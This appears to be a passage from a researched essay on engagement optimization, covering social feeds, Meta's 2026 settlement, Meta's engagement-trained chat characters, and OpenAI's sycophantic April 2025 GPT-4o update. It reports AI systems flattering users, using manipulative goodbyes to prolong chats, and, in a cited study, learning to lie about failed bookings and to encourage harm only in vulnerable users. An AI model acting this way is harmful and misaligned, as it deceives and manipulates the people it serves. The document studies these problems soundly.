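A company that makes its feed more tempting without making it better, for example by starting the next video automatically, raises p. This increases use but reduces the user's benefit. In the last row, the visits do more harm than good, so a person who understands what will happen deletes the app, cutting use from 29 posts to none. Engagement optimization can therefore work for a long time and then fail abruptly.

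More use can also be good for the user. Suppose the company leaves p at 50% and finds three more posts per visit that are worth the user's time. The user sees 14 posts, the same number as when the company raised p to 80%, but gets a net benefit of 12 instead of 6. To tell the two changes apart, the company needs evidence other than the number of posts seen, such as surveys or whether people choose to come back after a break.

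### The case for the feeds

People have good reasons to want a ranked feed. Someone who follows 500 accounts can't read everything they post, and the ten most recent posts are an arbitrary selection. Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall. They also cite research on YouTube in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through algorithmic recommendations. The Facebook users who deactivated their accounts knew less about current events. Most returned when the experiment ended, although habit and the wish not to miss out could partly explain that.

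Platforms have also accepted lower use in return for better products. YouTube lost a fifth of its views when it switched to ranking by watch time. In early 2018, Facebook said that showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), by Facebook's data scientists, describes an experiment in which people who got fewer notifications visited less at first, but after about a year were using the app more than before and were more satisfied. If Facebook had stopped the test after a few weeks, it would have kept the notifications.

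*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews public evidence and the experience of people who have worked on ranking. It concludes that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform, and that adding quality measures and users' survey answers improves retention further. If so, the owner of a feed has a selfish reason to look beyond clicks and minutes, and aiming for long-term retention would undo some of the damage.

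But retention tests would miss some of the harm. In the model above, a feed with p at 90% still gives its user a small net benefit, so the user stays, and the test wouldn't detect that the benefit had fallen from 9 to 1. It also wouldn't detect a collective trap, because people in a trap keep coming back. And companies don't always wait for long-run results. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world". An early version reduced objectionable posts but also the number of times people opened the app, so Facebook chose a weaker one. The company had a survey-based measure of quality, and it gave up some of that quality because sessions had measurably fallen.

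### Trials over harm to young users

Until 2026, harm to users rarely appeared in a social media company's accounts. In March of that year, two juries ruled against Meta on consecutive days. New Mexico won a child-safety case on March 24, with a penalty that Creative Collaboration's *Meta’s $145B AI programme overshadows the child safety lawsuits* (2026) puts at $375 million. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury sided with a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta and YouTube have both appealed.

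Meta and Google can easily pay six million dollars, but thousands of similar claims would be a significant expense. BingX's *Why Is Meta Platforms (META) Stock Down Today* (2026) reports that Meta's shares fell by 7.9% on March 26, a loss of about $120 billion in market value, and attributes the fall to the verdicts. BingX is a cryptocurrency exchange, not a news organization, and a single day's fall can have several causes. Still, a fall that large would make sense only if investors were considering future cases.

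The biggest of these began in Oakland, California, on August 18. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states accused Meta of deploying features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The states wanted around $200 billion in damages, according to Associated Press (2026). Meta settled on August 26, before Zuckerberg testified. It admitted no wrongdoing, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, so the $17 billion settlement doesn't establish that the states' claims were true. The experiments can't establish this either, because most of their participants were adults.

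### The terms of the settlement

News reports put the total of Meta's settlements at $17 billion or $18 billion, depending on whether they counted Texas. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced a separate one for more than $1 billion. Not all of the money is for harm to young people, since about $459 million settles older privacy claims, according to Newsfirst's *Meta Reaches $16.68 BN Settlement In US* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the $17.1 billion deal on the day the parties announced it.

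Meta (2026) says it will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The $12.7 billion averages $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta expected to record a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter. It didn't explain the difference, but ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today at an interest rate of 5%.

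Several of the required changes apply directly to the features that keep people scrolling. On Instagram and Facebook, users under 18 in the participating states will get these limits by default:

| | Starting terms | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app |
| Nighttime block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these two limits | Five years | Ten years |

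Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the nighttime block, and neither applies to direct messages. The stricter daily limit would make little difference to a teenager who already splits two hours evenly between the apps. Meta will also hide like counts, mute most notifications during school hours and show a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's recommender system doesn't personalize, and parents can require either setting. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years.

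The changes Meta announced don't alter what its ranking models predict or how much weight each action gets. Adults will see no change, and teenagers will still see posts ranked by the same kind of system, for up to two hours a day, unless they choose the other feed or their parents require it.

### Whether the price changes the incentive

Cobb (2026), in *Meta’s $18 Billion Settlement*, asks whether the deal is a wake-up call or just a cost of doing business. Investors seem to have taken it calmly. Meta's shares were up about 1.5% by midday on August 26, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Investors had known about the trial for months, and a certain $12.7 billion spread over a decade is better for shareholders than a small chance of losing $200 billion at once, so the rise doesn't mean they thought the harm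 was imaginary or the payment trivial. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to join the settlement and called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm.

The size of the payment matters less for Meta's future choices than the fact that it is fixed. Meta owes the same $12.7 billion whether teenagers spend more or less time on Instagram next year, so it saves nothing on this bill by making its feed less compulsive. A charge on each ton of pollution, by contrast, discourages pollution because the polluter saves money by cutting back. The extra time Meta gains from better rankings is still worth as much in advertising as it would have been without the settlement.

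The daily limit changes that calculation for some users. Once a teenager reaches two hours, a more tempting feed can't keep them scrolling that day unless a parent has lifted the limit or the teenager has found a way around it. Meta's engineers will have less to gain from keeping the heaviest young users scrolling, but as much as before from those who spend an hour a day.

The conditions about YouTube and TikTok address the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described. Meta argues that teenagers who run out of time on one app move to another. The argument is plausible, though it also suits a company that wants its competitors to face the same limits. A teenager who loses Instagram at midnight misses less if classmates lose TikTok too. Meta would pay up to $5.3 billion more if its rivals joined, so evidently it either values matching restrictions or doubts that it will ever have to pay.

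States may find it hard to force the holdouts to comply. Jackson reports that some critics doubt the limits would survive a constitutional challenge if a law or a court had imposed them, rather than Meta agreeing to them. Lawsuits are the more likely source of pressure. YouTube settled with the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky in May on confidential terms, and LegalReader quotes the district's lawyers as saying that about 1,200 other districts still have claims. If later awards rise with the hours that young people spend on an app, a company will be able to compare the legal cost of engagement directly with its ad revenue.

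## Meta's chat characters: a language model trained to raise engagement

A feed chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it for engagement changes what it says to people. This makes chatbots a more direct test of the training claim. Companies rarely publish how they train chatbots, but *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the language model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users create a character by giving it a name, traits and instructions, and can share it for others to chat with. The researchers' stated goal was to increase engagement. They trained 15 versions, V1 to V15, between January 2024 and April 2025, and Meta opened the product to the public on July 29, 2024, a week after V7.

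### From conversations to a reward model

Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B, its general-purpose language model, and put each new version through the same cycle. It first sampled conversations, removed those that failed privacy or safety checks, dropped near-duplicates and balanced the rest. For example, no character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% had to be the opening of a chat, because first impressions matter.

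Annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. A reward model learned to predict the annotators' choices. Meta threw out pairs in which one reply was much longer or had many more emojis, so that the model wouldn't learn to favor length or emojis.

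Meta trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry method, which statisticians developed in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. The model gives each reply a score r, and training tries to minimize

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

x is the conversation so far, including the character's description, y₁ is the reply the annotator preferred, and y₂ is the other one. The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the preferred reply scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the model gives a 73% chance to the choice the annotator made, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way around, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the first score up and the second down.

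The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two replies to the same message, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable. This matters when engineers look for difficult conversations to train on. Nie and colleagues found that picking the conversations with the lowest average scores would include four times too many roleplay and romantic chats. They instead picked conversations in which the scores of several possible replies varied widely.

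The last reward model Meta tested agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs from existing conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier reward models did little better than guessing on live chats collected after their training, which is one reason Meta kept repeating the cycle.

### Signals from users

Meta also trained smaller models to predict what users would do after a reply. It tried five signals and kept two: whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up.

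Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions directly as rewards. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. The researchers note that OpenAI had identified the same problem in ChatGPT. People also tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, so the model would also learn to give a long answer instead of asking.

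Meta used the two signals in a weaker form during training. For each sampled conversation, a model wrote several replies, and Meta kept the best one if its score was high enough. Meta ranked the replies mostly by the annotators' reward model and used the user signals to adjust the ranking. It then trained the chat model to imitate the selected replies, along with examples of safe behavior and material from Llama's original training. After a small round of corrections for safety and style, Meta used reinforcement learning, in which the chat model wrote several replies to one message and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from a reference version.

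Engagement also influenced how Meta trained the model. Meta adopted a different reinforcement learning method because it raised one measure of engagement by 1.5% in an A/B test. In another A/B test, conversations with the latest model were much better training data than conversations with older models.

### Breadth and depth

Each new version faced a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. Meta used two measures:

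breadth = (1/n) Σ Ȳᵢ

depth = Σ Sᵢ / Σ Aᵢ

Ȳᵢ is the share of days in the test that user i was active, and n is the number of users in the arm. Sᵢ is the user's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and Aᵢ is 1 if the user engaged at all and 0 otherwise. Breadth therefore rises when users are active on more days, and depth rises when those who engage at all engage more.

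Depth can also rise for a worse reason, the loss of light users. Suppose 50 light users send ten messages each and 50 heavy users send 50 each, for an average of 30. If a new model drives away 20 of the light users, the average rises 17%, to 35, although nobody has sent an extra message. Breadth would fall, so the two measures are more informative together.

The table compares each public version with the one in use before it. The last column shows how often the reward model rated the new version's reply higher in conversations from the public.

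| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% |
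| V15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements. Including V8 is slightly generous, because its breadth fell, though by less than the margin of error. V10, V11, V13 and V14 clearly gained in both breadth and depth, so their gains in depth probably didn't come from losing light users.

If every change had lasted and built on the one before, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74% over the eight releases. The tests ran for only seven days, so they can't show whether the gains lasted. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Letting characters draw pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and V10 gained partly because its characters began sending pictures without being asked.

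### The failure of V12

V12 had the best results with the reward model but the worst with users. In conversations from the public, the reward model scored its replies higher 70.7% of the time, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. In conversations from Meta's internal testing, the reward model scored V12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time.

This is an example of Goodhart's law in training. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those people have ranked, and reinforcement learning had pushed V12 to produce replies unlike them. Nie and colleagues concluded that the preference rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They write that later versions kept to this limit, but they report 68.1% for V14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 also exceeded the limit and did very well. V12 differed in the gap between the public and internal conversations,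 which looks like a better warning sign than a high rate alone.

### What changed in the replies

The characters became more cheerful. The share of replies with a positive tone, as judged by another language model, rose from about 45% to 60%. The share of replies that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. About half of the rise in positive tone came before the public launch, so the rise can't all be due to what the public rewarded.

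The characters also followed their instructions more reliably. In chats where testers mildly challenged them, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. From V13 to V15, the share of replies in the user's language rose from 62% to 86% for Hindi and from 58% to 98% for Spanish. Users presumably wanted these changes, which are good evidence that training for engagement can produce a better product.

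Emoji use is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues describe a spike around V11 and V12 that they later corrected, but their detailed figures show emojis in only about 16% of replies from those versions, compared with 28% in V1. In a separate experiment, they hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during reinforcement learning. The chat model had picked up emoji use from earlier messages in the conversations and amplified it. An undesirable trait can therefore spread during training even if the reward doesn't favor it.

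Some of Llama's other abilities declined. The table compares scores on standard tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | V2 | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

V7 was much worse than Llama at mathematics and programming, but it predates the public launch, so large-scale training on the public's behavior can't be the cause. Retraining a model for one kind of conversation often weakens skills that the new training material doesn't cover. After the launch, engagement rose while mathematics performance continued to recover and programming performance got worse, so engagement evidently didn't rise simply at the expense of intelligence.

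None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the engagement objective. That would require a second model trained on the same conversations, but with annotators ranking replies by something else, such as whether the user would be glad of the reply a month later. Engagement did shape the annotators' instructions, the choice of examples and the training method, so the first half of the training claim, that a commercial metric entered training, holds here. The second half is that the resulting behavior left users somewhat worse off.

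Meta's tests don't show whether the extra messages were good for users. Nie and colleagues say the characters are for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they don't report any measure of loneliness, regret or time spent with other people, and they don't report on individual users beyond a week. They also don't report revenue, so it is unclear whether the extra messages earned Meta anything. The best evidence about effects on users comes from experiments on other chatbots.

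### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, try to stop people from ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six apps in which a language model posed as a user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer alone. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative answers. It focuses on mental health, belongs to a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five, sold no premium extras.

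The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the chatbot gave a neutral answer, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity, and reported no more enjoyment than people who got the neutral answer. Other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to reply. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

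A company might drop such tactics if they drove customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The likelihood was 74 out of 100 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it was needy, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. It was 43 for the "one more thing" line. So the tactic that prolonged conversations most was also the one people objected to least. But the participants were reacting to an imaginary app, and real users might tire of the tactic with repetition.

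De Freitas and colleagues didn't test Meta's characters, and their audit can't show whether companies trained their chatbots to do this or the chatbots picked it up from human dialogue. But Meta's signals would reward it. A user who answers "weirdo" within ten minutes has continued the conversation, and counts toward depth just like a user who is enjoying it. Meta's annotators should help if they recognize manipulative replies and mark them down. They might not mark down the "one more thing" line, because it is polite and does make people want to read on.

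### Liking and wanting

People can want something more while liking it less, as some smokers do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that looked for this pattern. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, the same model Meta started from.

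The researchers made five versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much they sought a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies toward a trait. The chatbot was cold and formal at one extreme, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Yet people who had talked to warm versions were six points sadder when conversations ended than those who had talked to cold ones, and about six points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They didn't find the chatbot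 more helpful, and their emotional and social health was neither better nor worse.

A one-week test would have missed most of this decline. At the rates Kirk and colleagues measured, the warm versions would still have led by nine or ten points after five sessions. Annotators who judge a single reply, as Meta's do, see the warmth when it is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues make the same criticism of post-training in general, because developers usually collect preferences from single conversations.

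About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure includes people assigned to the cold versions, so it overstates the effect of warmth. The randomized comparison implies one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters instead of politics. The participants were ordinary adults who had short, scheduled chats, so the trial provides little evidence about people who choose a companion and talk to it for hours.

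Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and people found the most intense version off-putting. A company that trains for engagement would therefore tend to stop at the moderate level, avoiding the strangest behavior but producing the strongest attachment.

Flattery can also do harm that appears later. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot, which readily affirms the user's views, and others with a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. In a separate experiment, 500 people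 tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. A company that tested the three styles for engagement would probably choose it too, and its logs would not record how users felt about their friends.

### When companions help

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. The companion reduced loneliness consistently in a week-long study, and a further experiment suggested that it worked mainly by making people feel heard. Someone with nobody to call late at night may have no better option than a chatbot.

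It is less certain whether an AI companion reduces loneliness as well as a person does over a longer period. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

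A companion that aims at well-being may do better than one that aims at engagement. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which 486 college students either got Flourish, the app that let people leave, or carried on without it. The researchers asked students with the app to use it at least twice a week, which is modest by social media standards. The review reports that these students had better emotional and general well-being than those without it. Flourish also recommends coping exercises, and the comparison group got no substitute, so the conversations themselves may account for only part of the difference.

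### Effects over months

The longest study of companion users is less encouraging, but it is also weaker evidence of causation. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of the users didn't answer the second survey. People may also have turned to chatbots because their social lives were already shrinking.

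An experiment can separate these explanations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 625 American ChatGPT users. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see others in person more often, but it did not significantly change their mood or working hours. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from the chatbot.

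Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not companionship. A chatbot can evidently displace human contact just by being useful, so removing engagement from the training objective wouldn't necessarily prevent this. But if people moved time from their friends to longer chats with a character, that would register as a success in Meta's weekly tests.

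## ChatGPT and one-click feedback: the April 2025 update

OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, whereas Meta trained its characters to raise engagement, so ChatGPT is a harder test of whether a company's interest in measurable returns changes how a model treats people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had released it because users liked it in A/B tests.

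### OpenAI's account

OpenAI explained the episode a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it.

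The April update combined several changes, including newer data, better memory of past conversations and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

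For example, a user might ask whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. The model could give a frank answer or a flattering one, and training scores each by a weighted average of the primary signal and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if thumbs-up has 20% of the weight | 0.74 | 0.66 |
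| Combined score if thumbs-up has 40% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favors the flattering answer once thumbs-up has more than a third of the weight. Suppose its weight starts at 5% and three changes each add ten percentage points. Any one change raises the weight to only 15%, so engineers who test each change separately will see no problem. All three together raise it to 35%, which is above the threshold.

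OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec tells models to avoid it. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who chat with each model before release to judge how it behaves, thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

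The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was a problem, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples users had reported by then. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

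### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, includes several details missing from OpenAI's account. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

According to four employees, OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and the best performer was one the company called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but doesn't say that this version raised return visits. Feedback clicks from users helped to train HH and, if the employees are right, return visits helped it beat the other candidates.

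The two accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. In OpenAI's account, the company missed the problem. Its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. By the employees' account, some staff had identified the problem, but the company gave more weight to the numbers than to their judgment.

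Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described on the record how OpenAI came to rely on usage numbers. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, and some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

Withdrawing HH did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI described the restored version, known internally as GG, as more balanced. But GG dated only from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was public for only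 a few days, so it can't have caused most of the harm that people attribute to ChatGPT's flattery.

### Training on head-to-head choices

OpenAI was already using its customers' opinions in training before it used thumbs-up clicks. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025, describes an older and apparently more important method. Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reprints the article at greater length. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. People involved in the training said that this happened millions of times a day, and that OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

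Meta's reward model learned from similar comparisons, but annotators made them. Customers have the advantage of knowing what they wanted from the answer. But they may not be able to tell whether it is correct, and when they ask about their own plans or quarrels, they have a stake in hearing that they are right.

According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and pick one. These versions also brought more people to ChatGPT each day. One of the people who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump", but neither that person nor OpenAI gave a figure.

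Use of ChatGPT could have risen sharply with little improvement in its reasoning even if users weren't choosing flattery. Most people don't ask it to solve hard scientific problems, and a model that drafts clearer emails is more useful to them even if it is no better at physics. The number of daily users would rise whether the model became more helpful or more agreeable, so it can't be used to tell how much each contributed. Some employees had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but its popularity led engineers to keep relying on them in later updates.

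### Why a test can miss the harm

Flattery that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to a few. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

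Effects on such a small group are much harder to detect than effects on use. Suppose half of ChatGPT's users return the next day, and a new model raises that share by 1%, to 50.5%. By the usual rule for sample sizes, OpenAI could detect the change with about 160,000 users in each group. If the model also made signs of psychosis 10% more common, from 0.07% to 0.077%, OpenAI would need about 2.3 million users in each group to detect the increase. It has enough users for such a test, but it would have to look for the signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

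An experiment with simulated users suggests that training on feedback can also concentrate the harm on vulnerable people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on that feedback, let it talk to more simulated users and repeated the process. In a few rounds it learned harmful behavior in all four of the situations they had prepared:

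| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes encouragement | Encourage it |
| The user asks for a booking, which fails without the user seeing the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| The user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

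In the first situation, assuming that everyone rewards bad advice is unrealistic, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users gullible or overdependent people who rewarded encouragement. The rest were independent people who gave sensible feedback. The model learned to use the users' descriptions to tell the groups apart, and it encouraged the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, by picking up on other differences between the groups.

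Reviewers could easily miss this behavior. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to notice.

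Williams and colleagues simulated their users and chose situations where they expected trouble. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. So the experiment can't show how often a product like ChatGPT manipulates people. It does show that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently if their feedback rewards doing so and the conversation reveals who they are. ChatGPT's memory feature gives it such information about users. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

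### Why people prefer the sycophantic answer

Flattery can raise use among ordinary people only if they like it, even when it makes the advice worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) provides the best evidence that they do. The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 language models, which endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

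The Decoder describes a typical case. Someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans and asked if that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no cans.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an answer that took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got sycophantic answers with those who got critical ones.

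| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, told that the adviser was a person or an AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

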